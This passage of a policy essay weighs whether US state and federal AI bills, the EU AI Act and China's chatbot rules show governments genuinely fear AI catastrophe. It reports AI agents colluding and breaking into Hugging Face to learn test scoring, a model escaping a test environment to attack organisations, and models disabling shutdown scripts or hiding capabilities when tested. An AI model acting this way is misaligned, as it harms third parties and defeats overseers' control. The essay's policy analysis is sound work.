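Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. That is about $185 million a day. The largest SB 53 penalty equals about eight minutes of that revenue, and the $3 million that New York and Illinois can demand for a repeated violation equals about 23 minutes.

A delay would cost far more than the fine. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 1%, each day of waiting would cost the company about $1.85 million, so paying one fine would be cheaper than waiting a week. This comparison leaves out lawyers, auditors, bad publicity and the possibility that a prosecutor would count many violations, all of which make obeying the law more attractive. But they don't make the law expensive for a country. If the six companies in the White House accord each paid a thousand maximum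 fines under SB 53, the total would be $6 billion. That is about 0.8 on the earlier scale, compared with the 15 that an ambitious state gains if its rival slows down. A fine also moves money from a company to a state treasury, so the country loses some of its lead only if the fine leads the company to do less research or release its models later.

In its first year, SB 53 has shown little sign of slowing American companies, though nobody can know how fast they would have moved without it. In September 2026, eight months after the law took effect, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which was much more capable than its earlier models and harder to monitor. Irwin (2026) reports in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that some of the company's employees were "deeply concerned". SB 53 left the decision to launch with OpenAI, provided that the company followed its own framework.

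### State laws and national beliefs

A law passed in California is evidence about Californians, not about the national government, which tried for much of 2025 and 2026 to get rid of such laws. In June 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee was working on a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the committee worried that the plan broke the Senate's budget rules, so it rewrote the plan to make states comply in order to receive federal broadband money. The Senate rejected the plan 99 to 1. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans tried again that November. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes the federal opposition to concern that too much regulation would discourage AI development.

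Those attempts are better evidence of Washington's motives than SB 53 is. A fearful government might want one strong national law instead of fifty different ones, but it would probably not stop the states from regulating for ten years and put nothing in place of their laws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fearful government would try this with probability 0.1 and an ambitious one with probability 0.5. A rival that initially saw a 0.3 probability that the government was fearful would lower it to about 0.08 after seeing such an attempt.

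The later proposals are harder to interpret, because they offered federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), writes that officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI began to talk and act differently in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock thought it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but harmful on balance because it would override so much state law. In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would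 let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

By December, none of the three main federal bills would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The shift could reflect fear of catastrophe, but people also defend state laws for other reasons. For example, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI objected to the June draft partly because states had done more to protect children and consumers than the draft would.

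State laws are more useful to a rival that believes Washington fears AI catastrophe but doubts that it will act on that fear. A president who lost interest in AI safety could cancel an executive order in a day but could not repeal a California statute. Congress could still override the statute, so the rival would have to judge how likely that was.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". It later emerged that the company's agents had also taken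 over a German website in May. Irwin cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials learned of this weeks before the public did and kept it quiet.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had begun an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had sent both companies subpoenas and was seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

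These cases burden AI champions directly and could hurt them much more than an SB 53 fine. A court or regulator can demand internal documents, and a change in how a company designs its models could slow it down. But almost any government would act if one company's software broke into another company's computers, just as it would if an employee had done it. The FTC's powers over unfair and deceptive practices are far older than frontier AI, and it would use them against a company that misled its customers about anything else. An ambitious government has little reason to avoid either step, and in California's case the national government is not the one acting.

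The break-in also showed how little outsiders can learn from official incident reports. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the state's regular report on them contains only anonymised and aggregated information, according to the California Legislature's analysis. That protects companies and may encourage them to be frank. But an official in Beijing who wanted to know how often American companies lose control of their models, and how American regulators respond, would learn more from Reuters than from the state's report.

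### What the federal bills would let Washington stop

Members of Congress responded to the break-in within days. A House bill of 23 July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The Office of Rep. Lieu, promoting a requirement that companies be able to shut down their systems, complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly" use an export law against two Anthropic models.

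*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte and Trahan drew from their June draft, also dates from 23 July. It defines catastrophic risk using the same thresholds as California, 50 people or $1 billion. The Foundation for American Innovation praised the July version, which would let an official suspend a model's development or deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that developers would still decide whether to release a seriously threatening model. Both can be right, since an official could have the power to suspend a model without developers having to ask before releasing it. The group also complained that the bill would immediately and permanently override some state laws, although the private auditors it relied on would take years to establish themselves. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally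 backed the new version.

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Maloy is the only Republican among the sponsors of the three current proposals. Hashim and colleagues compare the three proposals and consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest.

| Proposal | What the government could stop | Who would test the models |
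|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Dangerous models, though with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | The release of any advanced model without approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | The release of models that fail federal standards, and growth in capabilities beyond a set rate | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require a level of human oversight that could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Act's evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them. Delaying internal use as well as public release makes the sacrifice larger, because it slows the developer's research. A developer that faces only a delayed release loses sales but can still use the new model to help build the next one.

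Suppose that the United States leads China by six months and that a licensing rule delays American research once, by a fixed amount. In the worked example, an ambitious state would give up at most 15% of its lead, and a fearful one up to 40%. Only a fearful government would therefore accept a delay of between about four and ten weeks. A shorter delay would prove nothing, because an ambitious government would accept it too, and even a fearful government would refuse a longer one. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a licensing law could be a real signal without stopping AI development for years. The signal would depend on how the regulator uses its power, because a licence granted in an afternoon would barely delay research.

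None of the proposals has become law, and sponsors give up little by publishing a draft. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. In September, President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Yet Hashim and colleagues think Schiff's licensing system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, a statute would mainly make the existing practice visible and harder to reverse, which would help reassure a rival that doubts the practice will last.

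### Selling regulation as free

Politicians who support regulation usually try to show that it will not slow American companies. Obernolte promised oversight "without undermining American innovation" and said the FRONTIER Act would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, stressed that the bill covered only a handful of companies. Maloy said the SAFE AI Act would give developers "clear rules", as quoted in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

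A single federal standard can be cheaper to follow than several state ones, and a revenue threshold spares small companies. Schiff (2026) reports in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the biggest AI companies are "clamoring for regulation". Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups warned about liability and harm to open-source developers. Opponents' fear of a chilling effect is more plausible for a law that caps the growth of capabilities than for one that requires companies to publish documents.

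The argument that a rule requires no sacrifice helps to win votes in Congress, but it makes the law useless as proof of fear. If the supporters are right, an ambitious government would pass the rule too. The law is still not proof if they are wrong, because legislators who expected no sacrifice have not shown that they were willing to make one, even if the rule later causes the country to lose half its lead. A rival needs to know how much the lawmakers expected to give up, and they have good political reasons to understate it.

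The legislative process also tends to weed out burdensome rules. Newsom vetoed the bill that could have kept models off the market and signed the one that required documents. New York cut the penalties in its law by nine tenths before it took effect. Companies' positions on a rule may be a better guide to its burden than its sponsors' speeches. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. A company that pushes for a weaker law probably expects the stronger one to hurt it. Its support for a law may mean that the law would burden it little, or that it would hurt competitors more.

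A poll by Transformer, a publication about AI policy, found that American voters want the next president to back a slowdown in AI, and Rep. Lieu's office cites another in which 86% supported a guaranteed way to shut AI systems down. A candidate who could win by promising to slow AI would not need to pretend that doing so had no downsides. But a rival government could then attribute the law to electoral advantage, which would offset part of what an ambitious politician sacrificed by backing it. The rival would learn that American voters are afraid, which might reassure it that the restraint would last, but it would learn less about whether people in government are afraid.

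### Inspection and liability

The best reply to this argument is that a government can give up more than speed. Rules that open companies to inspection and lawsuits might show that it is afraid even if they don't delay any models. An ambitious government that planned to promise restraint and then race in secret would not want auditors inside its leading AI companies or legal protection for whistleblowers, while one that meant to keep its word would mind them much less.

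This works better for inspection than for liability. Suppose a law made a developer pay 100 if its model caused a catastrophe. A government that put the chance of a catastrophe at a tenth would expect the law to cost its companies 10, while a government that saw no danger would expect it to cost nothing. Passing the law would therefore be a poor signal of fear, because a government without that fear would expect it to cost less. Liability for smaller accidents is different, because these happen whatever a government believes about catastrophe. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which seems to include break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. That would be a real expense, but a government might impose it simply to protect other businesses.

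How much inspections would reassure a rival depends on who sees the results. An ambitious government would welcome its own evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic, for the same reasons that it would fund a safety institute. It would be much less willing to let independent auditors publish their findings, because its rivals could read them and check whether American companies were keeping to any limits that Washington had announced. Beijing has demanded that American companies face audits. So although the SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three proposals, the independent testing in the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts could reassure a rival more, if the testers were free to publish.

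## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union already has stronger powers over frontier AI than any American state. Under its AI Act, officials can examine a model, ask for its withdrawal from the European market and fine its developer billions of dollars. But the Act isn't necessarily strong evidence that the EU fears an AI catastrophe, because most of the companies its toughest rules cover are American and the burden therefore falls mainly outside Europe.

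### Duties on the most capable models

The Act sets duties for developers of *general-purpose models*, which can perform many different tasks, and adds more when a model poses "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a model belongs in this class if it is at least as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reports that developers of such models must test them (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft.

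The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists dangers that these developers must address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Like California's definition of catastrophic risk, the list covers what a government afraid of AI catastrophe would want to prevent. The rules apply to any company that offers a model in the Union, wherever it is based.

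The Act's duties for model developers began in August 2025, but the Commission, the Union's executive body, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents and evaluate models. Under *Article 93* of the Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also make a developer's promises to reduce a risk legally binding. Developers don't need permission to release a model, so in that respect the Act is weaker than the licensing system some American legislators want.

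### The largest possible fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is more. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules, and also for withholding information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a request to restrict one. For a company that earns $17 billion a quarter, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, the most it could pay is

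$17 billion × 4 × 0.03 = $2.04 billion.

That is about eleven days of revenue, and about 2,000 times the largest penalty for a single violation of California's law. The real limit would be lower, because the Act uses the previous year's turnover and Anthropic's revenue has been growing fast. The Commission must also keep the fine proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel it.

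Fining Anthropic $2 billion would not be a sacrifice for the EU, whose public budget would receive the money. The size of the fine therefore shows how much pressure the EU can put on the company, but it is almost no evidence of what the EU would give up to prevent a catastrophe.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first big case came from the break-in at Hugging Face and from incidents in which an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

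OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies further requests. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the Union and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. In public, the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing their replies.

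A gap in the Act may hinder the investigations. The Act does not apply to models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Both companies lost control of their models during tests, and lawyers doubt that the Act covers such tests. Stanciuc describes the opposing view that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly.

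If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover the stage at which developers build their lead. Even the American companies that bear most of the burden would then lose sales in Europe but little of their research progress.

### Regulating other countries' companies

The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* observes that the Act "will overwhelmingly police non-European companies". Europe has the French developer Mistral, but no company among the industry's leaders. The rules also cover Chinese developers, but many release their models for anyone to download, and the Commission cannot easily recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

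In the worked example, an ambitious state would accept a loss of up to 15 to persuade its rival to slow down. Suppose the Act imposes a total burden of 20 on developers and European companies bear a twentieth of it, so Europe loses 1. An ambitious Europe with the same 15 to gain would pass the law unless it expected the law to cause it at least 14 in other losses.

An ambitious Europe would have a further reason to pass the AI Act. A law that directly burdens foreign companies can slow them, at least in the European market, even if nobody believes that Europe fears AI catastrophe.

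Europe spends little on enforcement. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in July 2026, less than half the number of technical staff at Britain's institute. Earlier in the year, according to Agence Europe, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In May five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned that the office's resources did not match its tasks. After the Hugging Face attack, Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Europe could have hired several hundred more people for a tiny fraction of the fine it can impose on Anthropic, and it probably would have if it were very afraid of losing control of AI.

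### Mistral and the dispute of 2023

Europe's willingness to make a sacrifice is easier to judge from cases in which its own companies stood to lose. The clearest case came near the end of the negotiations over the Act. At a meeting of national officials on 9 November 2023, Germany, France and Italy suddenly turned against plans to regulate foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products depend. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the reversal to pressure from national AI companies, particularly Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

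In a joint paper, the three governments then opposed binding legislation for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that breaking the codes would at first carry no penalties. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that governments should regulate how people use the models. In a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced, he compared a language model to the programming language C, which nobody regulates just because criminals can write malware in it.

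Negotiators agreed on the Act on 8 December after almost 40 hours of talks, and it included binding duties for general-purpose models despite opposition from the three governments. A few days later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, complained that Europe would be regulating things "that we will no longer produce or invent", according to Računalniške novice's *Emmanuel Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder*. Brussels Signal (2023) reported that he praised Mistral as an example of French genius and warned that Europe would have to revisit the rules if they drove its pioneers away.

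The outcome is some evidence of sincerity, since the Union imposed binding rules over the objections of its three largest members. But most of the other member states had no comparable company to protect, and the governments with the most to lose resisted. Those governments may still have feared AI but thought that codes of conduct would be enough, and the models of 2023 were far weaker than today's. Their resistance does suggest how far a government will go to protect a leading domestic AI company. Mistral was eight months old at the time and worth about €2 billion. An American government that put a similar burden on OpenAI or Anthropic, each worth hundreds of times as much, would be giving up far more than France was asked to.

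### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the Union amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for *high-risk systems*. These are uses of AI that could harm people's safety or rights, such as software that sorts job applications or controls a medical device. The rules on general-purpose models are a separate part of the Act.

| | General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-risk systems |
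|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Bias, errors, poor security |
| Who mostly pays | A few developers, most of them American | Businesses in many industries, including a great many European ones |
| When the duties apply | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | From December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for regulated products |

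The duties for sensitive uses will start 16 months later than planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, gives practical reasons for the delay: the technical standards companies needed were late, some national authorities were not ready, and compliance was more burdensome than expected. The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery under separate rules for that industry and relaxed a duty to train staff in the use of AI. But it also tightened the rules by banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

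A rival can learn little from this delay about whether Europe fears AI catastrophe. The postponed duties mostly concern everyday harms, and the Omnibus left the Commission's powers over frontier models in place. A fearful Europe with limited staff might well put off the rules on recruitment software and keep the rules on loss of control, but an ambitious Europe would probably do the same to spare its own businesses while continuing to regulate American ones.

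A rival can learn more from the Omnibus about how lasting European laws are. The Union amended the Act less than two years after it entered into force, before some of its main duties had begun. Changing the rules on frontier models would also take new legislation, but the Omnibus shows that European legislators can agree on such changes when businesses find the rules too burdensome.

### Slower adoption and investment

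Defenders of Europe's sincerity can answer that regulating AI harms Europe's own economy even when the companies are foreign. Developers may release models later in Europe or not at all. European businesses would then work with older tools, and investors might put their money elsewhere.

The costs of slower AI adoption could be large. In the worked example, Europe had to expect another 14 in costs before the Act could prove that it feared catastrophe. If the whole lead is worth $740 billion, as assumed earlier for the United States, 14 is about $104 billion a year. The Union's annual output is roughly $20 trillion. If AI adds 1% to output each year and the Act delays its use by six months, Europe loses about $100 billion a year, close to the $104 billion required. The growth rate and the delay are invented, but they show that slower adoption could cost Europe far more than any burden on Mistral.

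Evidence that the Act has caused such a delay is much weaker. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Commission officials planned to travel to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos. Britain's institute already had access in April. But Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public anywhere, so the Act may not explain the difference. Europe's shortage of investment also has causes other than the Act. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who follows the Act, told The Next Web that Europe lacked "the capital to finance our own alternatives".

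The Commission presents the Act as a way to speed up the use of AI by giving people and businesses more confidence in it, and European leaders don't describe slower adoption as a sacrifice they have accepted. According to Uuk, some campaigners for full enforcement go further and argue that enforcement would benefit European companies. Such claims make the Act weaker proof that governments fear AI catastrophe, as they do for the American bills.

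The Commission could send a much stronger signal by using its power to order the withdrawal of a leading American model that European companies rely on. Those companies would feel the loss within days, and an ambitious Europe would be reluctant to harm them. Withdrawing a European model for the same reason would send an even stronger signal.

### How Washington and Beijing see the Act

American officials tend to see European technology law as a burden on American companies. The Trump administration has criticised Europe's tough line on technology firms in general, BNN Bloomberg (2025) noted in a report on a competition case against Meta. The American testing center's mission includes opposing burdensome foreign regulation. Brussels has made it easier to suspect protectionism by campaigning for "tech sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology. Help Net Security's *EU begins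 enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) predicted that the new powers could worsen already tense relations with the American companies.

Europe also wants other countries to adopt limits. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the Union renewed its push for a global agreement on AI after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, having failed to persuade President Trump to support one. If European governments feared an AI catastrophe, they would need such an agreement, because a model built in California or Shanghai could cause a catastrophe in Europe. But they would also want one if their aim were to compete in AI, since it would remove the disadvantage that Macron complained about.

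Chinese coverage of the planned investigations has been more neutral. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), a short item based on a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, links them to worries about AI escaping control and does not suggest a hidden European motive. One news item is little evidence of what the Chinese leadership thinks, and state media have an interest in reporting the troubles of American companies. Even if Beijing came to believe that Brussels was afraid, it would still have to judge whether Washington was. It would also have reason to be wary of European warnings, since Europe is far behind China and the United States and would gain ground if both slowed down.

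## China's controls on its own AI companies

Washington has to judge whether Chinese fears of AI are sincere, just as Beijing has to judge American ones. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for better measures "to forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), in which MIRI, an American research institute, collected such statements. China also requires official approval for most chatbots before the public can use them, which the United States does not. This rule doesn't show that the Chinese government fears catastrophe, because the Communist Party has long controlled what people in China can read and write online and would want to approve chatbots even if it thought AI was perfectly safe. If fear of catastrophe did lie behind the rule, it would be stronger evidence than any American statute.

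### Steps to a legal release

The rules grew out of controls on online content. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion have had to file details of those algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services extended this system to AI that produces text, images or sound. A developer that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public now goes through five steps.

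1. **Preparing the model.** The company checks the sources of its training data, filters out unlawful material and trains the model to refuse forbidden questions.
2. **Security assessment.** The company tests the model or hires someone to do it. In 2024 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In samples, the model had to give acceptable answers at least 90% of the time and refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse.
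3. **Registration.** The company sends its results to the provincial cyberspace office, which runs its own tests and passes the application to the CAC. The company can open the service once the CAC has registered it.
4. **Labelling.** Since September 2025, companies have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and hidden labels in the files. Online platforms must look for the hidden ones.
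5. **Monitoring.** If the model produces unlawful content, the company must stop it, retrain the model and report the matter. Inspectors can ask how the company trained the model and on what data.

The 2023 measures formally require only an assessment and a filing, but officials turned these into something close to a licence by holding back services until satisfied with them.

Other Chinese texts on AI go much further than these rules in discussing catastrophe, but not all of them bind anyone.

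| Text | Legal force | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding | Assessment, registration and lawful content |
| Labelling measures, 2025 | Binding | Marking AI-generated content |
| TC260's testing standard | Voluntary in form, but companies need to meet it to register | Test questions and pass rates |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Official guidelines, without a law of their own | Stopping agents that misbehave |
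| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Advisory | All AI risks, including loss of control |
| General AI law | Still in preparation | Undecided |

The general law has been in preparation for years. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. In August 2026 a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). On 3 November the economic planning agency promised to speed up the legislation itself and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These announcements commit Beijing to very little, because they leave open what the law will forbid.

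### Months of waiting, but not for researchers

Registration can delay a product considerably. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, two weeks after the generative AI measures took effect. In *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), the Financial Times reported that officials were testing models with long lists of questions, many of them politically sensitive. An employee of one company said its model failed the first time for unclear reasons and the whole process took months.

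Chinese companies might have moved faster without the rules, but the delays have not kept them from releasing competitive models. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, lists several strong new models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro in August and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Zhou concludes that the gap with the United States is still narrowing.

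The 2023 measures exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer waiting for approval therefore loses sales but may lose hardly any research time. In the worked example, an ambitious state would give up as much as 15% of its lead to make a rival slow down, and a few months without domestic chatbot customers probably set China back much less than that.

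The state also gives AI companies some financial support. Local governments attract them with funding and cheaper rent, and the latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI one of the country's main development strategies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). The courts have been fairly lenient too. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes an opinion from the Supreme People's Court under which the provider of a software-based generative AI service is liable for harm only if it was at fault. In its commentary, the court does expect more care from developers as their systems become more autonomous, and the standard is stricter for robots.

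### Loss of control in the safety framework

TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. In the first version, the committee would not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. According to The Straits Times, the 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out that the framework also covers the use of AI to build weapons of mass destruction, and calls for agreed guidelines on catastrophic risks. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control, alongside the Party's usual attention to "information content".

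The latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is less speculative because models had begun to do some of these things by then. The committee cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that detected that they were being tested and hid their capabilities. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores, which closely matches the break-in at Hugging Face. In the preface, the committee warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of progress might escape human control.

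The framework discusses shutdown scripts, and a government concerned only with forbidden speech would not need to discuss them. Nor does it read like propaganda about American failures, since it names no American company in these passages. But it also calls innovation the "first priority" and tells regulators to leave companies room to make mistakes. TC260 lists foreign export controls among the supply-chain risks, which is a complaint about American policy rather than a warning about AI. The document has a full English translation, so it is plainly meant for foreign readers as well as Chinese engineers.

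The framework has no legal force. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in CCTV's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said it is guidance, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when they judge a company. Companies are meant to assess themselves, outside bodies to check the results, and regulators to carry out spot checks. A CAC official, Wang Zhiwei, admitted that this testing was incomplete, according to China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Among other things, it still lacked regular professional tests of models' safety guardrails, which would be an easy first step for a government that was very frightened of AI.

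The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents are more practical. Under them, developers should be able to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. These are sensible precautions against loss of control, but a bank or factory using agents would also want them. An ambitious government could adopt them simply to make Chinese agents easier to sell.

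### A warning in the Party's theory journal

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the global governance of AI. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. Eleven days later *Qiushi*'s website reran the part containing this warning, so the editors evidently did not consider it a mistake.

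In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. The wording is also somewhat uncertain, because some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

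Publishing such a passage has a drawback for a government that means to race. Officials across China look to *Qiushi* for how to think about policy, and those who believe that AI could kill everyone may be slower to promote it. If Beijing only wanted to fool Washington, an English-language newspaper would have been a more obvious choice. But Beijing knows that American analysts read *Qiushi* closely.

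Qing Yuan's proposals are much milder than the warning. They include better tools for detecting risks, emergency response systems, firm red lines, and help for developing countries. Qing Yuan also wants countries to build trust by cooperating first on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. In the essay, Qing Yuan never calls for slower development, and asks governments to leave industry "reasonable" room to experiment. Qing Yuan also attacks unilateral export controls, which Beijing would like Washington to lift whether or not AI is dangerous.

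An earlier commentary on the journal's website was more explicit. Writing after the attack on Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026) accepted in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* that loss of control was a real risk but insisted that refusing to develop or use AI was never the answer. Zhong blamed the accident on America's inattention to safety and, in the same paragraph, criticised Europe for regulating so strictly that it hurt innovation.

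None of this shows that the fear is feigned. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A government that holds this view can sincerely worry about a catastrophe and still expect tests and emergency plans to prevent it. But it would give up little of its position in AI, so Washington would struggle to distinguish it from an ambitious government that only claims to be worried.

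American leaders have shown no sign of treating Chinese documents as proof that Beijing fears an AI catastrophe. The News International reports that in September President Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax". A president who thinks that is unlikely to slow down because Beijing says it has those fears. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". China's short official record of the meeting adds little detail.

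### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

Washington has better evidence that Beijing can hurt its own companies. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have raised a record $37 billion or so. In April 2021, the market regulator fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its dominance of online shopping. The fine was about 2,800 times the largest penalty for a single violation of California's SB 53, and more than the European Union could currently fine Anthropic.

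Other measures hurt companies more than the fines did. In July 2021 the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it listed shares in New York, and Didi could not sign up new users for about 18 months. Regulators approved no new video games for roughly eight months. The government also barred companies from making a profit by tutoring schoolchildren in core subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry. Alibaba's share price fell by about four fifths between October 2020 and October 2022, although China's pandemic lockdowns and rising interest rates also contributed.

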